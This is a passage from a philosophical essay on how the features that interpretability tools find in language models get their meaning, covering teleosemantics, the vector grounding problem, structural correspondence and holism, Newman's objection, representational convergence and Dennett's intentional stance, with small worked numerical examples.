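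Another reply is that a feature means whatever the simplest function that fits the training data would pick out. This also excludes the drink of 2040. Something in gradient descent must favour some functions over others, since networks generalise to texts that were not in their training data.

But simplicity depends on what one starts with. A network that receives "coffee" as a single token has no easy access to its spelling, whereas a network that receives letters does. The feature that Ronge and colleagues found responds to the token "coff", so in that model a fragment of spelling may well have been simpler to detect than the drink. If we define simplicity by the network's own architecture, then whatever the network does with a new word is presumably the simple thing for it to do, and its response to "coffin" can't be an error. To count such responses as errors, we need a measure of simplicity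 that doesn't just follow the network's behaviour, and the obvious candidate is what seems simple to us.

Coelho Mollo and Millière regard the demand for fully determinate contents as a metaphysical worry that a scientific theory of representation doesn't need to resolve. This is reasonable for many purposes, since a biologist can study the frog without choosing between "fly" and "food". It is less satisfactory for someone who has to decide whether the coffee feature misfired.

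### Tracking the world or tracking words

For a model trained only on text, the hardest two contents to tell apart are coffee and talk of coffee. Stevan Harnad raised a version of this problem in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary can keep looking up symbols and finding more symbols, without ever learning what any of them refers to. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the new version the vector grounding problem, because language models work with vectors where older programs used symbols.

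The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) argues that language models can solve the grounding problem. On its account, an internal state has meaning only if it carries information about something in the world and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information.

The condition about information is easy to meet, because people wrote the training texts and what they wrote depended on what they had seen and done. The model gets this information about the world indirectly, but most people also know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written.

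The condition about function is the difficult one. A language model's immediate task is to predict tokens, and it can succeed or fail at that regardless of what the world is like. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that prediction can still select for states that track the world, because tracking it takes less capacity than memorising text. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 facts and fifty ways of phrasing each. A model could memorise all 50,000 sentences, or it could store the 1,000 facts and fifty patterns, which is 1,050 items. A network with limited capacity predicts better if it stores the facts and patterns.

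False texts show the limits of this argument. If a book says that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the update makes "Moon" more likely, though the wall isn't visible from there. A state that tracked what is visible and lowered the score of "Moon" would have made the prediction worse. Strictly, then, it is most efficient to track what people write, including their errors. Tracking the world helps prediction only as far as writers describe it correctly or the world explains their mistakes.

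Coelho Mollo and Millière are cautious about prediction and think their argument works best in restricted domains such as Othello-GPT's. Othello-GPT's weights alone didn't settle whether the "mine" direction was about discs or coloured lamps, but its training data came from games of Othello, which involved no lamps. If causes and training history fix content, the direction isn't about lamps.

Their main argument concerns the next stage, in which companies usually train a chatbot further on people's preferences between its answers. People are asked to prefer factually accurate answers, among other things. States that help to produce true answers then survive because they carry information about the world. If such a state later contributes to a false answer, it has failed to perform its function and misrepresents. It needn't be very accurate to be about something, just as an animal's alarm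 at predators can be wrong most of the time and still be about predators.

But the people who compare the answers can only prefer what they believe to be true, so when they are mistaken, training favors the answer they wrongly believe. "True" and "what the raters accept" coincide on all the other examples, and the two-laboratory argument applies again to those. The appeal to explanation has more force here, since careful raters mostly accept an answer because they checked it and it was true. A pupil whose history teacher believes a few falsehoods acquires some false beliefs about history, not beliefs about her teacher's opinions. It seems fair to treat a chatbot's states the same way, at least on subjects the raters could check.

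Training on physical tasks removes the raters from the process. When researchers train a language model on whether the robot it controls picks up a cup, some of the model's states survive because they carry information about cups. On this view, attaching the model to a robot without changing its weights does not change what its states mean.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, defend externalism, a related view on which content depends partly on things outside the system. They imagine a network called SmartCredit that gives Lucie a score of 550, so her bank refuses her a mortgage. Nothing in the arithmetic makes this number a measure of her creditworthiness, since with other training data the same program could have ended up scoring her politics or her taste in films. They start from the idea that SmartCredit's outputs are about credit risk because of its causal history,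 in which its designers trained it on the verdicts of human credit assessors. They argue that existing externalist theories fit humans too closely, and that we should make them more abstract before applying them to AI.

Lucie also points to a neuron in the middle of the network and asks what its output of 13,483 means. The bank answers that it doesn't mean anything by itself. The designers compared the final scores with the assessors' scores, but they never compared 13,483 with anything, so the history that explains what the final score means is less help here. Teleosemantics can explain more, because gradient descent adjusted that neuron too, according to its effect on the final score. But it may not be possible to put the neuron's job into words. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a network with such an unusual history may have contents that match no human concept, in which case even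 the best label for a feature would only be approximate.

### The same weights without the history

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact physical copy of him. The copy, called Swampman, walks home and talks to Davidson's friends, but he has no history. If content depends on history, his word "coffee" isn't about coffee, and he has no thoughts about coffee when he drinks it.

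Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a Swamp LLM, a model whose random starting weights happen to equal those of a trained model exactly. The two models always give the same answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the trained model's states can be about the world and that the Swamp LLM's can't, at least at first.

Copying a file is different, though the copy has never been trained either. Its weights have their values because they were copied from the original, whose weights were set by training. A newborn's heart likewise has the function of pumping before it has benefited anyone, because it descends from hearts that pumped. So the copies of a chatbot on thousands of servers can all have the same contents as the original.

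This is awkward for interpretability. The trained model and its swamp twin have the same activations, the same probes succeed on both, and every intervention has the same effect. Yet the label "coffee" is true of the feature in only one of them, and nobody could discover this by examining the networks.

This doesn't refute the view, because plenty of other properties also depend on an object's history. A perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery, though no examination of the paper will show it. History also explains why the trained model's features suit the world so well, which the weights don't explain. The swamp twin's features suit the world equally well, but only by luck.

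The worse difficulty is that the swamp twin's lack of history makes no difference to how it behaves from then on. Engineers using the twin would find "coffee" as useful a label for its feature as for the trained model's, and the label would predict the same errors. Somebody who wants labels to predict and control a network has little reason to care about its origins. A defender of the historical account can reply that the twin's states acquire functions as soon as people keep it for what it does, much as the functions of the states in Dennett's vending machine depend on where people use it. But this reply gives up much of what made the historical account distinctive.

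### Does teleosemantics assume what it should explain?

In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) raises a more basic objection, that teleosemantics explains why a state has one content and not another but doesn't explain how anything came to have content at all. Wu raises the same objection to four other approaches to the mind.

According to teleosemantics, a state that varies with its surroundings represents them only if something downstream, the consumer, uses the state in the right way. Wu accepts that natural selection involves no representation, but objects to relying on the consumer. Wu describes a system with a consumer as one that already uses its states as guiding representations, so using it to explain the first representations assumes what needed explaining. Wu expects any explanation of how that organisation arose to assume another such organisation,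 and so on. This would be Dennett's regress of meaning with a consumer in place of the little man.

The charge depends on what "use" means. The consumer of the coffee feature multiplies $z$ by $v$ and adds the result to a score. It can do this without treating $z$ as a representation of anything, just as the users in Baker and colleagues' account need no understanding. In a trained network, we can watch this organisation appear. At the start, $v$ is a random number near zero, and the feature responds to nothing in particular. Each update changes $v$ by a few hundredths. After enough steps, there is a feature that varies with coffee, a consumer that depends on it, and an explanation of why both are there. No step required anything to represent something already. There may be no exact step at which the feature starts to represent, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops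 being bald.

Wu would answer that this produces only a statistical encoding, a state tuned to patterns in the data. Wu is asking about states whose use is sensitive to what they are about, and whose failures count as failures within the system's own organisation and not just for an observer. This is stricter than what teleosemantics requires. The frog that snaps at pellets all day and starves has failed by the standard of its mechanism's function, but nothing in the frog has to detect the failure. Someone who thinks real representation requires a system to detect its own errors won't find it in the frog's eye or be satisfied by gradient descent, which corrects errors from outside and stops when training ends.

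So the charge of circularity fails, since selection and use can both begin without representation. But Wu is right that describing how a used and selected state arises doesn't yet show that being used and selected is all there is to having a content. Wu supports this doubt with studies showing that language models make mistakes when familiar wording doesn't match the logical structure. Those studies date from 2023 and 2024, which makes them poor evidence about current models, and a model could make such mistakes and still have some states with contents. The doubt doesn't depend on the studies, though. To answer it, a defender of teleosemantics has to show that selected functions explain what we wanted contents to explain, above all the difference between getting something right and getting it wrong. Selected functions explain this fairly well for flies and pellets. For "coffee" and its rivals,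 they explain it only where the training data included cases that distinguish the rivals, or where one of them better explains why training kept the feature.

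## Meaning fixed by relations among features

A dot on a road map looks like every other dot. It stands for a particular village because of where it lies relative to other things on the map, such as north of the market town and east of the river. Perhaps features get their meanings in the same way. The invented coffee feature would then mean the drink if its nearest neighbours in activation space were features for tea and espresso, but it would mean the letters *cof* if its nearest neighbours were features for *cog* and *cop*.

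This idea has an advantage over the crude causal theory because it allows for error. If a feature's neighbours fix its content, rather than the things that activate it, "coffin" could activate the coffee feature every day and each activation would still be a mistake.

### Resemblance and its user

Philosophers call the relation between a map and its region a structural correspondence. Items on the map can be paired with items in the region so that the relations among the first mirror the relations among the second. O'Brien (2015), in *How Does Mind Matter?*, calls this second-order resemblance, to distinguish it from sharing a property, as red paint and a tomato share a colour. He and Jon Opie developed the idea as a theory of mental content. The idea suits brains because thinking of a tomato doesn't require anything in the brain to turn red.

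O'Brien argues that resemblance can explain why a device succeeds, which causes alone can't. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools, until it closes a switch and lights the furnace. The cold causes the bending, but the strip is useful because its curvature changes in step with the temperature. The furnace would never light if the cold affected the strip without changing its shape, but the thermostat would still work if the shape matched the temperature by coincidence. Resemblance explains the device's success well, but it is weaker evidence about what the strip represents, because the curvature also changes in step with the height of the mercury in a thermometer on the wall.

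O'Brien agrees that resemblance isn't enough for representation. Two cars from the same assembly line closely resemble each other, but neither represents the other. He thinks a representation also needs a user. A painting's user is someone in whom it prompts thoughts. Requiring such thoughts of a user inside the head would start the regress of meaning, so for inner states he replaces the thoughts with a change in how the creature is disposed to behave, which we can presumably explain without more representations. Dennett's command that goes straight to the shovel works in much the same way.

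In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, Cummins (1996) gives use a smaller role. He holds that a representation has its content independently of what the system does with it, and he explains error by distinguishing this content from the target, the thing to which the system applies the representation. A hiker with an accurate map of the wrong valley makes a mistake when she applies it to the valley she is in. Similarly, the coffee feature could represent coffee while the network applies it to a coffin. But Cummins relies on functions to determine the target, so his account of error faces the difficulties of saying what a state's function is.

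### Which correspondences matter?

Researchers have found many correspondences between language models and the world, several of which Williams (2025) discusses in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that words for similar colours, such as "violet" and "purple", tend to produce similar activations, so the activations partly reproduce the arrangement of the colours. The match was modest but statistically significant. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions along which the activations for historical events are ordered roughly by date.

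Williams warns against concluding from this that the models represent colours or dates, because structural correspondences are everywhere. Distances in a frog's neural activation space might by chance match the distances between some asteroids. He therefore asks whether the system exploits the correspondence, which involves two further conditions.

A relation among features can help fix their meaning only if later processing is sensitive to it. If neurons differed slightly in colour, their shades might mirror something in the world, but nothing in the brain would respond to the shades. Later processing does respond to some relations between activations. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) extracted a vector that a model added when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector elsewhere often made the model go from other countries to their capitals, such as from China to Beijing,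 though it had no effect in 37% of cases.

The other condition is that the system succeeds because of the correspondence. Chen and colleagues (2023) used a probe to find directions for latitude and longitude, then pushed the activations for cities away from their true coordinates. The models got worse at naming the country each city is in. This suggests that the models relied on the correspondence with geography, but patterns in how people write also partly mirror geography, so the models may have been using a map of which place names occur together.

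Williams proposes a way to tell these apart. Texts may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, so the map of capitals and the map of word use differ in places. A researcher could adjust the activations to fit one map more closely, then the other, and see which change improves the model's performance more. Whether a change counts as an improvement depends on whether the model's task is to predict text or to give true answers, which Williams determines from its training. His version of the structural account therefore needs the training history as well.

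### Holism and the dictionary of features

The map comparison suggests a more radical view, holism about meaning, on which expressions mean what they do because of their relations to many or all of the other expressions in the language. Grindrod (2026) argues in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that language models embody a picture like this, but he doesn't claim that the picture must therefore be right about human language. In a language model, each word has a vector, and words with similar meanings have vectors close together. The individual coordinates of the vector for "queen" mean little by themselves, but the vector is close to those for "king" and "princess".

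Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore's well-known objection to holism is that if a word's meaning depends on all the others, two people who differ about any word seem to mean different things by every word. The holist might reply that their meanings are at least similar, but similarity within one person's space of meanings doesn't tell us how to compare two spaces. Grindrod answers that researchers compare two spaces by looking at each word's neighbours. Two models treat "queen" alike to the extent that the words nearest to it are the same in both, even if the models have different numbers of dimensions.

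Sparse autoencoders seem to threaten holism because they produce separate features, each with its own label. Perhaps "king" gets its meaning from the features that add up to its vector, such as "royal", "masculine" and "leader", and is close to "queen" only because the two share some of these features. The features might have their meanings independently of one another, in which case holism would be false.

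Grindrod replies that the features don't look like the basic parts of meanings. He examines the word "growing" in an early sentence of *Moby-Dick*, using an SAE that Trenton Bricken and colleagues trained on a small model. Only four features contribute noticeably. One responds to forms of the verb "grow", another to words ending in "-ing", a third to words connected with the first person, and the fourth to verbs about the body. The first feature carries nearly all of the word's meaning, so the four together hardly break that meaning into simpler ideas. A dictionary of 34 million features also has far more entries than English has words.

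Features can add up to an activation without being parts of its meaning. Suppose somebody prints each English word on a separate sheet of paper, cuts each sheet into ten strips, and finds he can reuse some strips to rebuild other words. The strips are parts of the printed words, but not of their meanings.

Grindrod concludes that features belong in the network of meanings alongside words. Related features lie close together, as related words do. In Anthropic's large dictionary, for example, the feature for Helen Keller is near the one for Jane Goodall. He sees one obstacle. A network needs separate items to connect, but features are directions, and there is always another direction between any two, so there could be infinitely many features. He answers that most of these don't count, since we shouldn't expect to find a meaningful feature halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems".

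That seems right, but it relies on our sense of what is meaningful. On a holistic view, each feature's content depends on the rest, so if a reader uses this sense to choose which directions belong to the network, the reader has helped to fix all the contents. It would be better to count a direction only if later layers respond to it in some distinctive way. Holism would then depend on facts about how the network uses its directions.

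Closeness between directions is also a less reliable sign of related meanings than it appears. In the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, neighbouring features had partly similar directions only because there was no room to put them further apart. A holist who looked only at the angles would wrongly conclude that those features had related meanings.

### Four features and two sets of meanings

Suppose, however, that every angle does reflect a relation between meanings. Would the angles be enough to determine what the features mean? Take four features with these directions, each of length one:

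$$f_1 = (0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0), \quad f_2 = (0.8,\ -0.6,\ 0), \quad f_3 = (1,\ 0,\ 0), \quad f_4 = (0.6,\ 0,\ 0.8).$$

Multiplying two directions number by number and adding the results gives their cosine similarity. For $f_1$ and $f_2$, that is $0.64 - 0.36 = 0.28$. The full table is:

| | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ | $f_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 1 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| $f_2$ | 0.28 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
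| $f_3$ | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.60 |
| $f_4$ | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 1 |

Suppose we measured how closely coffee, tea, cups and plates are related in the world, perhaps by how often people use them together, and got the same numbers. If $f_1$ means coffee, $f_2$ tea, $f_3$ cups and $f_4$ plates, the relations among the features match those in the world exactly. But they match just as well if $f_1$ means tea and $f_2$ means coffee, because swapping the first two features leaves the table unchanged.

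Adding a fifth feature may not break the tie. Suppose it is close to $f_1$ and far from $f_2$. If tea leaves are related to tea as coffee beans are to coffee, the fifth feature could equally well mean coffee beans, which would make $f_1$ coffee, or tea leaves, which would make $f_1$ tea. A real network has thousands of features in an irregular arrangement, so it may well have no exact symmetry of this kind. But real correspondences are only approximate, and several assignments might fit about equally well.

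### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised a deeper problem, which doesn't depend on symmetry. In 1927, the philosopher Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions, the kind of thing one could tell a blind man about a picture. Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that if we knew only its structure, we would know almost nothing about that world.

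One of his examples of a structure is a society of four people in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, and no other pair is acquainted. Four dots on a circle have the same structure if each dot is related to its neighbours. So do any four objects, such as a key, a spoon, a stamp and a candle, if we may choose the relation, because we can list the pairs that count as related: key and spoon, spoon and stamp, stamp and candle, candle and key. So if all we know is that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure, we know only that the world contains enough things (p. 144).

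Newman considered the objection that a relation defined only by listing the things it relates is not a real one. He answered that real but trivial relations are just as easy to find, for instance between things whose names come from different alphabets. And anyone who insists on important relations needs a way to tell which ones are important when nothing else is known about them.

Some philosophers think the objection is less damaging. Votsis's *Is Structure Not Enough?* (2003) argues that Newman never showed structural knowledge to be uninformative. Lutz's *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two readings of it. If Russell's claim is only that some relations or other exist, it amounts to a claim about the number of things. If we know the structure of particular relations, we know a great deal, though not which objects stand in them.

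The four features illustrate Lutz's second reading. Once we decide that angles correspond to how often people use things together, only two of the 24 ways to assign the four meanings fit the table. Without that decision, the features could stand for a key, a spoon, a stamp and a candle. The holist can't choose "similar in meaning" as the relation, because the relation was supposed to explain meaning.

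### Do all networks arrive at the same map?

If very different networks ended up with the same arrangement of features, that arrangement might come from the world they learned about. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge towards a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's view that the things we see are shadows of a single underlying reality. In this analogy, images and texts are two such shadows.

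They tested this by giving pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. They compared the models with two kinds of measurement. For the simpler kind, they found the ten pictures that the vision model placed closest to a given picture, then counted how many of their captions were also among the ten that the language model placed closest to the given picture's caption. The other kind, which includes centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of pictures in the vision model with those between all pairs of captions in the language model. Scores of both kinds were higher for more capable language models.

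Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, asked how much of this would happen by chance. With 1,024 pairs, two unrelated models would share about $10/1023$, or 1%, of their neighbours, whatever their size. But the chance level of CKA rises with the number of dimensions, and larger models have more dimensions. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so they have more chances of a high score.

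To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and recomputed the best score many times. Let $\tau$ be a score that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceed. The corrected version of a real score $s$ is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right).$$

In an invented example, a small model that scores 0.50 with a $\tau$ of 0.40 gets $0.10/0.60 \approx 0.17$ after correction for chance. A large model that scores 0.60 with a $\tau$ of 0.55 gets only $0.05/0.45 \approx 0.11$, so the rise in raw score from 0.50 to 0.60 came from chance.

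Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between shared neighbours and ability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that different networks come to place the same things near each other, but not at the same distances, and they name this weaker claim after Aristotle. Grindrod's holism requires only the weaker claim, since he compares meanings by their neighbours.

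Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) criticize this correction in *From Plato to Aristotle*, pointing out that the best real score and the best shuffled score can come from different layers, so subtracting one from the other can remove a genuine trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85. When they instead compared the models' middle or final layers, the corrected trend kept its original direction. They regard agreement about the whole table as an open question.

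Agreement about neighbours is also open to doubt. Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that it collapses on much larger collections if only the ten nearest neighbours are still counted. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the change of scale, since the ten nearest of a million pictures are far more alike than the ten nearest of a thousand. Two models can agree that a picture of a café belongs with other café pictures but disagree about which ten are most like it.

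*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that even if every network arrived at exactly the same table of similarities, we still wouldn't know what the networks represent. Similarity scores can show that two systems organise their information in the same way, but not why a state has one content and not another, or which of its activations are errors, so Fodor's disjunction problem would remain. Convergence is also compatible with the modest explanation that models trained on large datasets develop similar structures because those structures are useful.

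The swap example supports Landau and Keren. Even if a thousand networks all had the table for $f_1$ to $f_4$, both assignments would fit every one of them. Convergence is evidence that the structure isn't an accident of one network's training, which matters because many SAE features depend on the random seed, but it doesn't help us choose between coffee and tea. Landau and Keren recommend studying what representations do in particular tasks and which later parts of the network use them.

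The experiments also relied on knowledge that wasn't in either table. People who could see what the pictures showed had to match each one with its caption before anyone could count shared neighbours.

### Anchoring a few features

Newman noted that a theory in physics can have several interpretations with the same structure, but that only one of them involves our perceptions, which is enough to single it out (p. 147). Similarly, if something other than structure fixed the contents of a few features, the structure might fix the rest.

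In the example, one anchor is enough if it fixes the meaning of $f_1$ or $f_2$. If training history or use shows that $f_1$ means coffee, then $f_2$ must mean tea. Learning that $f_3$ means cups and $f_4$ means plates would not help, because coffee and tea would still be interchangeable. The anchor also has to be correct. If we wrongly anchored $f_1$ to tea, $f_2$ would become coffee, and we could not detect the mistake from the table because it would still fit perfectly. By Newman's argument, we also have to anchor the relation, by showing that the network uses closeness in activation space to track some particular relation in the world.

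With good anchors, relations among features could help fix what many of them mean. Nearly all features in a large dictionary have neighbours, while few have a training history that anyone could reconstruct. If we knew that the neighbours of the invented coffee feature were about tea, espresso and breakfast, we would have reason to call its activity on "coffin" an error, even if that activity sometimes helped predict text about funerals.

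However, any uncertainty about what an anchor means carries over to the features interpreted through it. If it is unclear whether the tea feature is about the drink or the word, the coffee feature next to it will be unclear in the same way, because words for drinks are related to one another much as the drinks are.

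## Meaning as the best available interpretation

To explain what something means, Dennett starts with what the whole system does and how an outsider could best make sense of it. The other half of his view, splitting the homunculus into simpler parts, was not meant to explain meaning.

### The intentional stance

Someone playing chess against a computer could in principle predict its next move from the voltages in its circuits, which Dennett calls taking the physical stance. With an alarm clock, most people take the design stance and assume that it will do what its makers designed it to do. The chess player assumes that the computer wants to win and can see that her queen is undefended, so she expects it to take the queen. She is taking the intentional stance, which means treating a system as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicting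 that it will act on them. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Dennett counts anything whose behaviour we can usefully predict this way as an intentional system.

In *Brainstorms* (p. xvii), Dennett asks what two people have in common if they both believe that snow is white. He answers that each "can be predictively attributed" the belief, even if they share no brain state or step in a common program. He admits that this looks circular, but thinks it becomes informative once we have a systematic way of making such attributions. Similarly, two machines built from different materials can be in the same state of the same program, because one scheme of description fits both and predicts what they will do.

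### A coin detector in two countries

This seems to ignore a difference between people and machines. The chess computer's inner states are about queens only because people built it and use it to play chess, whereas the player's thoughts seem to be about queens without anyone's help. Philosophers call the first kind of meaning derived and the second original, or intrinsic. Dennett denies that anything has original meaning.

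Dennett's example, in his 1987 essay "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality", is an American drinks machine with a coin-testing device. A quarter puts the device into a state he calls Q, but so does a certain kind of metal slug. Then somebody ships the device to Panama and installs it in a machine that takes quarter-balboas, which match American quarters in weight, size and metal.

| Object inserted | State of the device | In the United States | In Panama |
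|---|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Q | correct | mistake |
| Quarter-balboa | Q | mistake | correct |
| Slug | Q | mistake | mistake |

Q means "US quarter" in one country and "quarter-balboa" in the other, even though nothing inside the device has changed. Similarly, one researcher counted the coffee feature's activity on "coffin" as a misfire, and another counted it as a success.

The regress would start again if the explanation stopped at the owners' wishes, just as it would with the researchers' purposes. So Dennett argues that people are in the same position as the coin detector. He borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's idea that animals are survival machines for their genes. On this view, our inner states get their meanings from the jobs they do in a machine designed by natural selection, which has no wishes to explain.

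In his *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett recalls being "dumfounded" that so many philosophers dismissed or ignored this suggestion. *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* takes it seriously enough to examine the biology, but rejects the inference from "natural selection designed us" to "our meaning is derived". The word "derived" is misleading here because it suggests that something already had the meaning and passed it on, and genes have no thoughts to pass on. It is clearer to say that, for Dennett, a state's meaning depends on its function, and working out that function is itself a matter of interpretation.

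That last clause separates him from the defenders of teleosemantics, who hope that history will settle exactly what something's function is. Dennett imagines a tribe that uses the word "glug" for an invisible, explosive gas in their marshes, which has always been methane. When visitors show them acetylene, they call that "glug" too. They have made a mistake if "glug" means "methane", but not if it means "gaseous hydrocarbon", and nothing in their past use of the word favours either reading. The example of the two laboratories that trained identical features on "coffee" raised the same difficulty. Defenders of teleosemantics have to look for some further fact that settles such cases, while Dennett thinks there isn't one.

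In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (1990), Dennett argues that an inner text stating what something means would be one more text to interpret. He once umpired a baseball game, gave the thumb signal for "out" while shouting "safe", and couldn't say which he had meant. Even if a scan had found both intentions written in his brain, it would not have helped the players settle the call.

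Dennett thinks we should interpret minds as archaeologists interpret old machines. The Antikythera mechanism is a set of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck. Researchers concluded that it showed the motions of the planets because the speeds at which its wheels turn would have made it good at that. The maker's testimony would have been useful evidence, but it wouldn't have settled the question, since an inventor who sets out to build an alarm clock may end up with something that works only as a paperweight.

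### When a pattern is real

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) responds to the worry that meaning, on this view, depends only on the interpreter. It begins with pictures made of 900 dots, arranged in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, so the picture shows five black bars. A program then changes some of the dots at random. To decide whether the bars are still there, Dennett asks how many bits it takes to send the picture. Sending every dot separately takes 900 bits. If a shorter description also reproduces the picture, the picture contains a real pattern.

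Suppose that the rule for drawing the bars takes 50 bits and that nine dots, or 1%, are wrong. Ten bits are enough to give the position of a wrong dot, because $2^{10} = 1024$, so the whole description takes

$$50 + 9 \times 10 = 140 \text{ bits}.$$

If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing all 225 of them brings the total to 2,300 bits, which is far worse than sending every dot. But there are better codes. If each dot has a probability $p$ of being wrong, an efficient code needs on average only about

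$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per dot to record the errors. For $p = 0.25$ this is 0.81, and the total is about $50 + 900 \times 0.81 \approx 780$ bits. The bars are real after all, and they were real before anyone thought of the better code. At $p = 0.5$ the total is 950 bits and the pattern is gone. Dennett accordingly requires only that a shorter description exist, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

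Dennett extends the argument from dots to beliefs using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. A large enough grid could contain a computer that plays chess. A spectator could predict what the grid will do by calculating trillions of cells through many thousands of steps, or by working out white's best move. The second method will sometimes fail, because the program may play badly, but it saves an enormous amount of work. Dennett thinks we attribute beliefs to one another for the same reason, and that the beliefs are real in the same sense as the bars.

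### Features as compression

One can put the features of a sparse autoencoder to the same test. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending a friend a network's activations. One could send the raw numbers, or send only the active features and their values and let the friend rebuild the activations with the decoder. If $L_0$ features out of a dictionary of $D$ are active at a time, and each value takes $B$ bits, the cost per token is at most about

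$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

The term $\log_2 D$ is the number of bits needed to identify an active feature. For an SAE trained on GPT-2, with 25,000 features, 65 active at a time, and 7 bits per value, the total is $65 \times (7 + 14.6) \approx 1{,}405$ bits. The raw activations have 768 numbers and take $768 \times 7 = 5{,}376$ bits.

The friend also needs the decoder, which contains 25,000 vectors of 768 numbers, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits per number. The reduction in bits per token makes up for this after roughly 39,000 tokens, which is very little text by the field's standards. The comparison slightly favors the SAE, because its copies capture only 93% of the variance, but the reduction is large enough that the SAE has clearly found a real pattern in Dennett's sense.

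A sparser dictionary isn't always more economical. If every possible text of 128 tokens had its own feature, only one feature would be active for each text, but identifying it would take about 2,000 bits. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently from multiplying by the 7 bits for the value instead of adding them, as its formula does.) Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained SAEs of different sizes on pictures of handwritten digits, all with the same accuracy. The most economical one's features looked like pen strokes, which several digits could share. The features of sparser SAEs resembled whole digits, and those of denser ones were small fragments.

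The shortest description used parts that a person might also pick out, which is encouraging. However, this shows that the features are real patterns in the data, not that they mean anything. An SAE could presumably also compress the activations of an untrained network, because such a network preserves much of the sparse structure of its input.

Choosing the label that gives the shortest description does not solve the disjunction problem. A short description can have exceptions, which one could count as errors, but recording them makes the description longer. Suppose that in a text of about a million words, the coffee feature is active on every "coffee" and on one "coffin". Recording the position of that exception takes about 20 bits, because $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million. If the label "coffee or coffin" takes 15 bits more than "coffee", the single activation on "coffin" is enough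 to make the total description shorter with the longer label. Only very rare mistakes count as noise on this test. A mistake that keeps happening is a pattern, so the shortest description makes it part of the meaning.

The intentional stance has an advantage here over plain compression. It starts from what a rational system ought to believe, so an interpreter can use it to identify a mistake even when the system makes it regularly. But working out what a system ought to believe requires knowing its situation and goals, which the activity of one feature doesn't reveal.

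### An interpreter who need not exist

According to *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, critics have attacked, "often intemperately", the idea that meaning is rooted in a stance we can choose whether to adopt. Their objection can be reconstructed as follows. If the coffee feature means "coffee" because somebody finds it useful to describe it that way, Dennett has moved the homunculus from the machine to the person interpreting it, and the regress continues with that person.

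Dennett can reply that an interpretation only has to be possible. A grain of salt is soluble even if it never touches water. Likewise, a belief is something one can attribute to a system to predict its behavior, whether or not anyone does. He adds that creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns that we miss, and that these patterns "would be there all along". A network running overnight in an empty building therefore has whatever contents the best interpretation would give it, and there is no second interpreter to explain.

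This reply stops the regress, but it still refers to interpreters. *Real Patterns* speaks of a "loose but unbreakable link to observers", since a pattern is by definition something that one could recognise. The definition of belief also still mentions attributing beliefs, which only something with beliefs seems able to do. The account therefore doesn't explain what meaning consists of in terms that don't presuppose it. Dennett wouldn't mind, because he thinks it was a mistake to try to reduce talk of beliefs to other terms. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, argues that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate to explain belief, and complains that Dennett avoids saying exactly how the level of beliefs is related to the physical levels below it.

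### Ties

The reply also assumes that there is one best interpretation. Suppose that features A and B are each active on 10% of inputs. An SAE could represent them with those two features, or with three: "A without B", "B without A" and "both". As with the blue square, the combined feature makes the code sparser, but description length doesn't always favour it, as one can see by adding up $H$ for each feature:

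| Inputs on which both are active | Bits with two features | Bits with three features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 2.5% | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| 5% | 0.938 | 0.859 |

At an overlap of about 2.5%, the two dictionaries tie. Anyone who knows which of the two features are active can work out which of the three are, and vice versa, so an ideal code would need the same number of bits for both dictionaries at every overlap. The table shows differences because the formula codes each feature separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues want features that make sense one at a time, since people can't keep thousands of interactions in mind. That is sensible, but the activations don't favor either dictionary here, so the choice between them depends on the reader's needs.

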